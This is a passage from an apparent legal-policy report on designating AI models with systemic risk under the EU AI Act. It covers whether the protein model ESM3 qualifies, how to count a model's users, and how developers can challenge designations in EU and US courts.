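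The language condition in the Commission's guidelines suggests that ESM3 is not a general-purpose model. The Commission included this condition because, in its view, no other type of output gives a model such wide capabilities. ESM3 accepts keywords for a protein's function, but these are hardly language in the guidelines' sense. The guidelines also list models of weather or physical systems as examples of models that are not general-purpose. Qureshi and colleagues reply that ESM3 predicts structures, designs sequences and identifies functions with little retraining, and that these are distinct tasks even if they all concern proteins.

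Annex XIII names biological sequences as a type of input or output, so its drafters evidently thought that a general-purpose model might work with them. This also supports the argument that a model that handles only proteins can be general-purpose, but it does not show it, because a language model that can read DNA would fit the example too.

### ESM3 under the seven criteria

Suppose that the Commission accepted ESM3 as general-purpose. It would then have to apply Annex XIII.

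| Criterion | ESM3 | Supports designation? |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Parameters | 98 billion at most, 1.4 billion in the open version | No |
| (b) Data | 771 billion tokens, about 5% of DeepSeek-V3's | No |
| (c) Compute | About a ninth of 10²⁵ FLOP at most | No |
| (d) Inputs and outputs | Protein sequence, structure and function | Yes |
| (e) Evaluations | A leading protein-design model, but no measured help to an attacker and no sign of autonomy | Partly |
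| (f) Business users | Qureshi and colleagues give no figure | Unknown |
| (g) End-users | No figure | Unknown |

The best case for designation combines criteria (d) and (e). Because the annex refers to state-of-the-art thresholds for each type of input and output, the Commission could compare ESM3 with the best protein models instead of the best chatbots, and ESM3 would rank near the top. However, Article 51(1)(b) still requires capabilities equivalent to those of the most advanced *general-purpose* models, and excellence in a single field does not seem to meet that requirement.

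The evidence that ESM3 is dangerous is thin. Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, from intention to release, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They based these judgements on the model's documentation, and acknowledge that the judgements are subjective and that no experiment has confirmed them. They also cite Peppin and others, who concluded in 2025 that current biological tools are unlikely to add to real-world risk.

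Part of this disagreement is about whether small gains at several steps matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker has a 50% chance of completing each of seven steps, and so a 0.5⁷, or 0.8%, chance of completing them all. If a tool raises the chance to 60% at four of the steps, the total doubles to 0.6⁴ × 0.5³, or 1.6%. But if the attacker has only a 1% chance at one of the other steps, such as obtaining materials, the same help doubles the total from 0.016% to 0.032%, which is still tiny. The Commission would have to know both the starting point and the increase, and it doesn't know either for ESM3.

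The strongest argument against designation is still that ESM3 is not a general-purpose model. If performing several tasks within one science made a model general-purpose, many specialised scientific models with more than a billion parameters would qualify, and their developers would owe the ordinary duties on documentation and copyright. By designating ESM3, the Commission would also depart from its own guidelines to impose duties on a developer that had relied on them. Articles 90 and 92 apply only to general-purpose models, so whether ESM3 is one would have to be settled before the panel could send an alert about it or the AI Office could demand access to test it.

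Qureshi and colleagues propose that the Commission revise the guidelines, for instance by adding a test of generality within a specialised field. The Commission can do this alone. A slower alternative is to amend Article 51 so that the Commission can designate any model that meets the Annex XIII criteria, general-purpose or not. They also suggest adding biological models to the EU's export controls on dual-use goods, though those controls would do little about misuse inside the EU. The amendment is the better solution because it would address dangerous specialised models explicitly, and the Commission would not have to stretch the word "general" to cover them.

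### Counting a model's users

Criteria (f) and (g) concern a model's reach rather than its capabilities. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), another of the Joint Research Centre's outside studies, proposes a way to measure reach, which it defines as the number of people who interact directly with a model. This includes someone who types a question into a chatbot but excludes someone who reads an article the chatbot wrote, because otherwise every internet user would be within reach of every major model.

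Each company that makes a model available would report its user numbers every month, even if another company developed the model. Amazon, for example, would report how many people use Anthropic's models through its cloud service. For each model, the company would count registered users who sent more than a set number of requests that month, internet addresses from which unregistered users did so, and customers who connected their own software to the model. The set number should be above one, to leave out people who only tried the model once. The Commission would then add up the reported numbers.

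Röttger and colleagues suggest two approximate thresholds. A company would have to report if it served thousands of users across all its models. They expect this to cover hundreds of companies. A model's reach would count towards systemic risk only if the model had millions of users. Because nobody knows the current numbers, they would start the reporting several months before fixing either threshold.

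They reject easier measures such as download counts and search statistics, which show popularity rather than use and miss models that nobody can download. They also reject surveys, because most people don't know which version of a model they are using.

Their method counts some people twice. They consider this negligible, but it might matter near a threshold. If one chat service reports 1.2 million users of an open model and another reports 900,000, the total is 2.1 million. If 200,000 people use the model on both services, the true number is 1.9 million, and the model would wrongly appear to exceed a threshold of 2 million. The Commission could treat the total as a reason to look more closely.

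It is also unclear whether the Act allows such reporting, a question Röttger and colleagues leave open. The Commission's powers to obtain information about general-purpose models apply to their providers, and a company that only hosts someone else's model may not count as a provider. The proposed threshold also differs from the annex, which presumes that a model has a high impact if it has at least 10,000 business users. The Commission would have to keep applying that presumption unless it changed the annex. Finally, Röttger and colleagues expect a model to gain or lose its status as its monthly numbers change, but Article 52(5) makes a developer wait six months before it can ask to have the designation removed.

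### Whether wide use can replace capability

The Act's wording suggests that the Commission could designate a model that is popular because it is cheap or comes with new phones, even if it is not among the best. Article 51(1)(b) refers to capabilities *or* an impact, and those words and the two criteria on users would have little purpose if every designated model also had to be at the frontier. The Commission's questions and answers likewise say that systemic risks can come from the most advanced models or from "other models that have an equivalent impact".

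The objection to designating a model for its impact alone comes from Article 3(65), which defines a systemic risk as one specific to high-impact capabilities. A weaker model lacks those capabilities, so strictly it can't pose a systemic risk however many people use it. Article 51 also requires an impact equivalent to what point (a) sets out, but point (a) mentions only capabilities. The better reading is still that impact can be enough, because otherwise part of Article 51 would have no effect. But the Commission should then have to identify a harm comparable to those it expects from the most advanced models, and not simply point to a large number of users.

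Röttger and colleagues describe how a widely used model with a political slant, or stereotypes about women or minorities, might cause such a harm by gradually shifting the views of millions, even if it barely influences any one person. They think that wide use alone is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but that harms of this kind are almost certainly happening already.

The Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, so a small harm to many people and a small chance of a disaster can be equal risks. Suppose a popular model does €2 of harm a year to each of 10 million users, or €20 million in total. A frontier model with a 1 in 5,000 chance each year of causing a €100 billion disaster has the same expected annual harm. These numbers are invented, and nobody can yet measure either risk well. A regulator might also reasonably give the disaster more weight, even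 though the expected harm is the same.

However, models that pose equal risks can need different duties. Röttger and colleagues found that, in the draft code of practice they examined, duties such as protecting a model against theft mainly address frontier capabilities. General duties, such as assessing and reporting risks, could also cover bias. The developer of a widely used model with mediocre capabilities would therefore have to protect it against theft, even though thieves could get a more capable model elsewhere.

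Designating models by reach also makes the class harder to interpret. If the class contains both the strongest models and the most popular ones, people can no longer infer from membership that a model is capable, and developers can't predict from test results alone whether their models will be included. Until the legislature creates a separate class for widely used models, with duties that suit them, the Commission should use its power mainly to designate strong models below the compute threshold, and treat a large number of users as a reason to examine a model first.

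## Challenging a designation in court

A developer can ask the EU's General Court to annul a designation, and can appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. No court appears to have ruled on a designation based on an AI model's capabilities. The Commission has announced no such designation, and the California and New York laws rely on compute and money instead. The best guides are EU judgments on large online platforms and a US judgment on an insurance company.

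Some of the platform cases concern the Digital Services Act, which has a threshold of 45 million monthly users. Others concern the Digital Markets Act, under which the Commission designates "gatekeepers", companies that control access between businesses and their customers. The Digital Markets Act is closer to the AI Act, because it presumes that a company is a gatekeeper based on numbers such as users and market value, but lets the company argue that it is an exception.

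### Decisions a developer can contest

Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) lets a company challenge only an act that binds it and changes its legal position. The EU General Court applied this condition strictly in *Apple v Commission* (*Judgment of the General Court (Eighth Chamber, sitting with five Judges)*, 2026). The Commission had classed Apple's iMessage as a messaging service under the Digital Markets Act, but decided after an investigation that it was not an important gateway. Apple still wanted the court to strike out the classification because competitors might use it against the company later. The court refused to examine this challenge because the classification alone imposed no duties and the Commission would have to assess iMessage afresh before designating it.

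Applied to the AI Act, that reasoning gives the following results.

| Act | Can the developer challenge it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Designation on the Commission's initiative | Yes | It places the model in the class |
| Rejection of the developer's arguments | Almost certainly | It refuses a release from duties that the developer had a right to request |
| Refusal to reassess | Probably | It keeps the duties in place despite new reasons |
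| Acceptance of the arguments, with unwelcome findings | No | The developer got what it asked for |
| Qualified alert from the scientific panel | Probably not | It only prepares a possible decision |

The Commission could dispute two of these answers. It might argue that rejecting a developer's arguments changes nothing, since the duties come from the Act itself. But EU courts allow a challenge to a refusal if the decision requested could have been challenged, and accepting the developer's arguments would have ended its duties. The Commission might also defend a refusal to reassess by relying on the rule that nobody can challenge a decision that merely confirms an earlier one. The developer could answer that Article 52(5), in the text the European Commission publishes, requires the request to give new reasons, so the refusal has to address something the first decision did not.

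A developer can still contest errors in an alert when challenging a designation based on that alert. If the Commission never replies to the developer's arguments, the developer can call on it to act under Article 265 TFEU, and sue if it still has not responded after two months.

A model can also have high-impact capabilities without any official decision, in which case there is no decision for a court to annul. To get a court ruling, the developer has to either notify the Commission about the model, argue that it is an exception and sue if the Commission disagrees, or wait for a fine. If it challenges a fine, the court can also change the amount.

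Apple also failed when it used the challenge to its designation to attack a duty to make the iPhone's operating system work with other companies' products. The EU General Court held that a company challenging a designation can question the rules on which the designation is based, but not duties that follow from it. A developer could therefore argue that Article 51 of the AI Act is invalid, but would need a later decision enforcing the Act's testing duties before it could argue that they are excessive. Apple could ask the Commission to specify what compliance required, but the AI Act has no such procedure.

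### Who can sue, and by when

The developer named in the decision can sue. Anyone else has to show that the decision affects them directly and individually, which is hard for a company that only builds products on the model. Competitors may want to sue when the Commission does not designate a rival. LexisNexis' *Opera v Commission at the EU General Court* (2025) reports on a hearing about whether the browser company Opera can contest the Commission's decision not to designate Microsoft's Edge. A ruling for Opera would help an AI developer that has to meet the duties when an equally strong competitor does not, but only if the Commission had made a decision about the competitor's model.

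A developer has two months from notification to challenge a designation, plus ten days that the court's rules add for distance. If it receives the designation on 1 March 2027, the last day to file is 11 May. After that, the decision stands even if it was unlawful, and the developer can only wait until it may ask for reassessment.

The same time limit applies to ChatGPT's designation as a search engine on 31 August 2026. If OpenAI received the decision that day, it had until 10 November to sue. There is no public sign that it did, and the law firm's note on the designation on Mondaq mentions no challenge. But the EU publishes notices of new cases some weeks after companies file them, so a case filed near the deadline may not be public yet.

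A developer can still pursue its case after the Commission drops the designation. Wolters Kluwer's *The Chicken or Egg Dilemma*, a commentary on *Meta v Commission* (June 2026), explains that the Commission had released Facebook Marketplace from its gatekeeper status only for the future, whereas an annulment removes the designation from the beginning. According to Brandstätter (2025), in *Stripchat urges EU court to annul 2023 DSA designation*, the operator of the pornography site Stripchat asked for an annulment even though the Commission had withdrawn its designation earlier that year. An AI developer has a practical reason to do the same, because an annulment would undermine any fine for breaching the extra duties while the designation applied.

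Meta waited 33 months from designation to judgment, and Apple 34. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, waited only ten months because it asked for a fast procedure and offered to drop some of its arguments in return. An AI developer should probably do the same, since its model would be several generations old after 34 months.

### Duties during the case

Suing doesn't suspend the designation. A judge can suspend it under Articles 278 and 279 TFEU if the developer has a plausible case, would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm before the judgment, and has interests that outweigh the public's.

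Companies that ask a court to suspend their obligations while a case is pending usually struggle to show irreparable harm. ByteDance argued that complying with the Digital Markets Act would force it to reveal secrets about how TikTok profiles its users. The General Court rejected its request because the company had not shown the necessary urgency, according to The Verge's *Tiktok interim measure rejected eu general court*. In September 2023 the court's president did suspend Amazon's duty under the Digital Services Act to publish a searchable archive of advertisements, because the information could not be made secret again once published. Six months later the Court of Justice reversed that order, giving more weight to the public interest in the law taking effect.

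AI developers would find it harder than Amazon did to show irreparable harm. Most of the extra duties involve testing, security and reports to the Commission, which has to keep trade secrets confidential. The money spent on complying doesn't count as irreparable harm, because a company can in principle claim it back. The harm from an order to keep a model off the market would count as irreparable if a small company with only one product could show that it would go bankrupt before the judgment.

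### Arguments that have worked and failed

Article 263 allows a challenge on four grounds: the authority lacked competence, broke an essential procedural rule, broke the law or misused its powers. Failing to give reasons or a fair hearing is a procedural error. Errors of assessment, disproportionate decisions and unequal treatment count as breaches of law.

The leading case on rebutting a presumption is *Bytedance v Commission* (EU General Court, *Judgment of the General Court (Eighth Chamber, Extended Composition)*, 2024). TikTok had 125 million users in the EU in 2022, nearly three times the user threshold, and ByteDance was worth more than €75 billion. ByteDance argued that its EU revenue was low, that its value came mainly from China, and that most TikTok users also used competing networks. The court held that the company had to call the presumption into question "with a high degree of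 plausibility" and that mere doubts were not enough.

ByteDance did win some points of principle. The EU General Court held that the Commission can't dismiss an argument merely because it contains no figures, and that low EU revenue could be relevant even though ByteDance had exceeded the alternative threshold for market value. By the same logic, the Commission couldn't dismiss a model's poor benchmark results simply because the model was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

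The high standard of proof is less certain to carry over to the AI Act. The court derived it from two words in the Digital Markets Act, "exceptionally" and "manifestly", and Article 52 of the AI Act contains only the first. Under the Digital Markets Act, an argument that meets the standard can lead to a full market investigation. The AI Act has no second stage, so a developer would have to meet the same standard to win outright, which is a good reason for a lower one. The court would probably still require a developer to show more than an even chance of being right, given the word "exceptionally" and the requirement of "sufficiently substantiated" arguments.

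ByteDance has appealed, and its lawyers argued in May 2026 that the General Court had merged two separate tests. In October, Advocate General Andrea Biondi, who advises the Court of Justice, recommended dismissing the appeal. According to The Straits Times' *Setback for TikTok as EU court adviser backs gatekeeper label*, the judges follow such advice in about four out of five cases and were expected to rule within months.

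The same case shows why a developer should submit all its evidence at the start. Wolters Kluwer's *Take a Big Basket, Everyone Looks Small* reports that the General Court refused to consider rebuttal evidence that ByteDance had not already given the Commission. Under the AI Act, arguments have to accompany the notification, so the court would probably refuse to consider results from a benchmark run six months later. A developer that had only forecasts when it notified should send its results to the Commission as soon as it has them, before the decision, so that they are at least in the file.

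**Measurement.** The fashion retailer Zalando reported 83 million monthly users, then argued that only about 31 million counted, because the rest had looked at goods that Zalando sold itself. In *Zalando v Commission* (September 2025), the General Court held that the Commission could count all 83 million, since Zalando couldn't tell which users had seen other sellers' products. A developer that can't separate the compute that improved its model from the compute that didn't should likewise expect all of it to be counted.

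A company can't easily avoid a threshold by dividing its product, either. Apple described its app stores for phones, tablets, watches, computers and televisions as five services, only one of which was large enough to meet the threshold. The court accepted the Commission's view that they were one service with one purpose. A developer that sold lightly modified copies of a model under five names would probably fail too. But the court said the Commission should separate services by the same criteria companies use to count their own users, because otherwise companies couldn't be certain how the rules applied to them. That would help a developer that had followed the Commission's guidelines on what counts as one model.

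**Equal treatment and proportionality.** In *Amazon v Commission* (November 2025), Amazon challenged the threshold itself, which is 10% of the EU population (Court of Justice of the European Union, press release *DSA*, 2025). Amazon argued that a shop does not pose the same risks as a social network and that the duties restricted its freedom to do business. The General Court accepted that large marketplaces can also spread illegal goods and content to many people, and left the choice of threshold to the legislature. Zalando had already lost similar arguments. Both companies said they would appeal.

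A developer whose model used a lot of compute but performs poorly could complain that the law treats it like the developers of leading models. It would probably lose, because Article 52 already lets it prove the difference. Pointing to an equally strong model that the Commission had missed wouldn't help much either. Under EU law, nobody can claim the benefit of a mistake made in someone else's favour, and in *Bytedance* the court said that earlier decisions about other companies don't bind the Commission. Wolters Kluwer's *The DMA’s Little Piece of Heaven* notes that ByteDance's own plea of unequal treatment failed.

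**Outdated facts.** Meta won the most important victory so far, over Facebook Marketplace. The law presumes that a service is an important gateway if it had enough business users in previous years. But the service must also connect businesses with consumers, and Meta had changed the rules in 2023 to keep businesses off Marketplace. According to Wolters Kluwer, the court found that the Commission had barely examined the changes made that July, two months before the designation. By the Commission's own method of identifying businesses, none were left. The court annulled that part of the decision for lack of reasons, but upheld the designation of Meta's Messenger, which the Commission had explained clearly.

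This ruling suits the AI Act's moving threshold well. If three much stronger models come out between the test and the decision, the Commission must consider whether the tested model is still among the most advanced. After the decision, newer models no longer help the developer in court, because judges assess a decision on the facts at the time it was made. A stronger model released a week later is a reason to reassess the designation, but not to annul it.

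**The right to be heard.** ByteDance showed that the Commission had relied on an undisclosed finding that TikTok belonged to a wider "ecosystem" of services. The EU General Court agreed that this infringed the company's rights but did not annul the decision, because the Commission's other reasons were sufficient. To win annulment on this ground, a company has to show only that a different outcome "cannot be totally ruled out". This could be easier to show in an AI case. If the Commission reran a benchmark, did not disclose the result before its decision and relied mainly on that result, the developer could plausibly argue that it would have found the fault in the run.

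A court can annul a decision because the regulator used the wrong kind of legal act. The Digital Services Act charges designated companies a yearly fee based on their number of users, and the Commission set out its method for counting users in the decisions that fixed the fees. In September 2025 the General Court annulled those decisions for Meta and TikTok (T-55/24 and T-58/24) because a method that important should have been in a delegated act, which Parliament and the member states can block. The court kept the fees in force for up to 12 months so that the Commission could correct the legal form.

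A developer could make the same objection to a benchmark formula that the Commission had never put in a delegated act. The Commission has a fairly good reply, because the fee rules expressly required a delegated act for the method, while Article 51 allows "appropriate" tools and Annex XIII lists benchmark results among the evidence. The Commission can probably use a benchmark as evidence about one model. But if it applied the same formula and pass mark to every model, it would in effect be setting a general rule, which would be much easier to challenge.

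### How closely judges examine the science

On complex technical questions, EU judges look for a "manifest error" rather than deciding for themselves which of two experts is right. This review is stricter than its name suggests. Since *Tetra Laval* (2005), a merger case, judges have checked whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, whether it includes everything relevant, and whether it can support the conclusion.

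EU courts balance their restraint in reviewing technical judgments with strict procedural requirements. In *Technische Universität München* (1991), the Commission refused to waive customs duty on a university's Japanese electron microscope because it considered a European microscope equivalent. The Court of Justice found the decision invalid. Nothing showed that the Commission's experts knew the relevant sciences, the university had had no chance to explain what it needed, and the Commission gave inadequate reasons. A decision to designate an AI model as "equivalent" could be found invalid on the same three grounds.

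A dispute over titanium dioxide, a white pigment, shows how closely EU courts will review the calculations behind a classification. The EU had classed some powders as suspected carcinogens, partly because of a study in which rats inhaled the particles. The EU's experts calculated whether the dose had simply overloaded the rats' lungs, but they used the density of single particles, although the particles stick together in less dense clumps. The General Court annulled the classification in 2022. In 2025 the Court of Justice upheld the annulment because the experts had not considered everything relevant, but it said the General Court had gone too far in judging the science itself.

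A developer should show that the Commission overlooked something, such as a token limit that cut off the model's answers, rather than ask the court to prefer its own benchmark to the Commission's. DeepSeek-R1's failed run in the table of 33 models would be easy to challenge this way.

### Review in the United States

American courts review most federal agency decisions under the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires them to set aside decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". Under *State Farm* (1983), an agency fails this test if it ignores an important aspect of the problem, relies on factors Congress didn't intend it to consider, or gives an explanation that contradicts the evidence. Judges defer most when an agency makes predictions at the frontier of science.

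*Loper Bright* ended deference to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, but judges still defer to the agency's findings about what a model can do. Congress can also explicitly give the agency discretion, for instance by letting it choose "appropriate" tests. Judges then check only whether the agency stayed within its limits and reasoned sensibly.

The closest American precedent is *MetLife v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016). After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created the Council to designate companies whose distress could threaten the financial system. The Council designated the insurer MetLife in 2014, and a federal judge rescinded the designation for three reasons. The Council had promised in its guidance to assess how vulnerable a company was to distress, but it assumed that MetLife was in distress and denied that it had changed its approach. It had never estimated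 the losses that MetLife's failure would cause other companies. It had also refused to consider what the designation would cost MetLife.

All three could cause problems for an agency that designates AI models. If the agency had promised in its guidance to consider how likely misuse was, it couldn't just assume that a high cyber score would lead to a catastrophe. It would need to estimate the harm, though for AI that estimate might be little better than a guess. However, *MetLife* is only a trial court's decision, and no higher court reviewed it because the government dropped its appeal in 2018. The court's point about cost also depended on the wording of the statute in that case.

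American companies may find interim relief easier to get. In 2021 a federal judge blocked the Defense Department's listing of the phone maker Xiaomi as a Chinese military company, six weeks after Xiaomi sued. The department had based the listing on an award to Xiaomi's founder and on the company's investments in 5G and AI. The judge saw no good reason to infer military ties from technologies that are becoming standard in consumer electronics.

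None of this helps under a statute like California's SB 53, where no official decides in advance which developers are covered. If the Attorney General thinks a developer has ignored the law, he can sue for up to $1 million per violation. The state then has to prove that the law covers the developer, ordinarily as more likely than not, and the judge hears both sides' experts without deferring to either. Proving coverage is mostly arithmetic if the threshold is set in compute. If it were set by capability, each court could choose a different test, and a developer would learn its status only after the alleged violation. The developer could ask a court for a declaration beforehand, but only if a real dispute with the state had already arisen.

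### A score within the margin of error

Suppose a company's model was trained with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so no presumption applies. The Commission designates the model as equivalent to the most advanced ones because it scored 1.06 on a weighted set of four benchmarks, where the threshold is 1.00. The standard error is 0.13, as in the earlier calculation. If nothing else is known about the model, the chance that its true score is above the threshold is Φ(0.06/0.13), or 68%.

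The company ran the same benchmarks again with new questions, scored 0.90, and sent that result to the Commission before the decision. The average of the two runs is 0.98, with a standard error of 0.09, and the chance that the true score is above the line falls to 41%.

The company's best argument in Luxembourg is that the evidence can't support the conclusion. The Commission knew that the result was uncertain, had a second result that supported the opposite conclusion, and could have ordered a third run for about $4,000 by Hobbhahn and colleagues' rule of thumb. It also never explained why 1.00 was the right threshold. The company would also argue that the formula belonged in a delegated act.

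The Commission would answer that any threshold produces close cases and that 1.06 was its best estimate. Recital 111 calls for an overall assessment, so the score was only part of the evidence. The Commission could also invoke the precautionary principle, under which EU authorities may act against serious risks before the science is certain. That principle is established for health and the environment, but even there authorities must first carry out a proper scientific assessment.

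| What the decision contains | EU annulment case | US review of an agency | US enforcement case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the score of 1.06, with no second run and no mention of error | Probably annulled | Probably sent back | The state could win, at 68% |
| The score of 1.06, with the company's 0.90 ignored | Annulled | Sent back | The state probably loses, at 41% |
| Both scores discussed, a fault found in the company's run, and other tests that show a strong model | Upheld | Upheld | The state probably wins |

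The American columns apply to a statute that covers models *capable* of a certain performance. If the statute instead covered any model that *scores* at least 1.00 on an official run, the score itself would determine whether the model is covered, and the company would lose unless it could show that the run was faulty or the rule irrational.

The presumption would change the European result, because the side with the burden of proof will usually lose when scores are this close to the line. If the model had used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the company would have had to prove that the model lacked high-impact capabilities. Even a score of 0.94, just below the line, would give only a 68% chance that the true score was also below it, and a court that followed *Bytedance* would hardly call that a high degree of plausibility.

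A company that wins in court might still have to carry the duties. After an annulment, the Commission could run the test again, explain the margin of error and designate the model a second time. An American judge can send a decision back to the agency and leave it in force while the agency corrects its reasoning.
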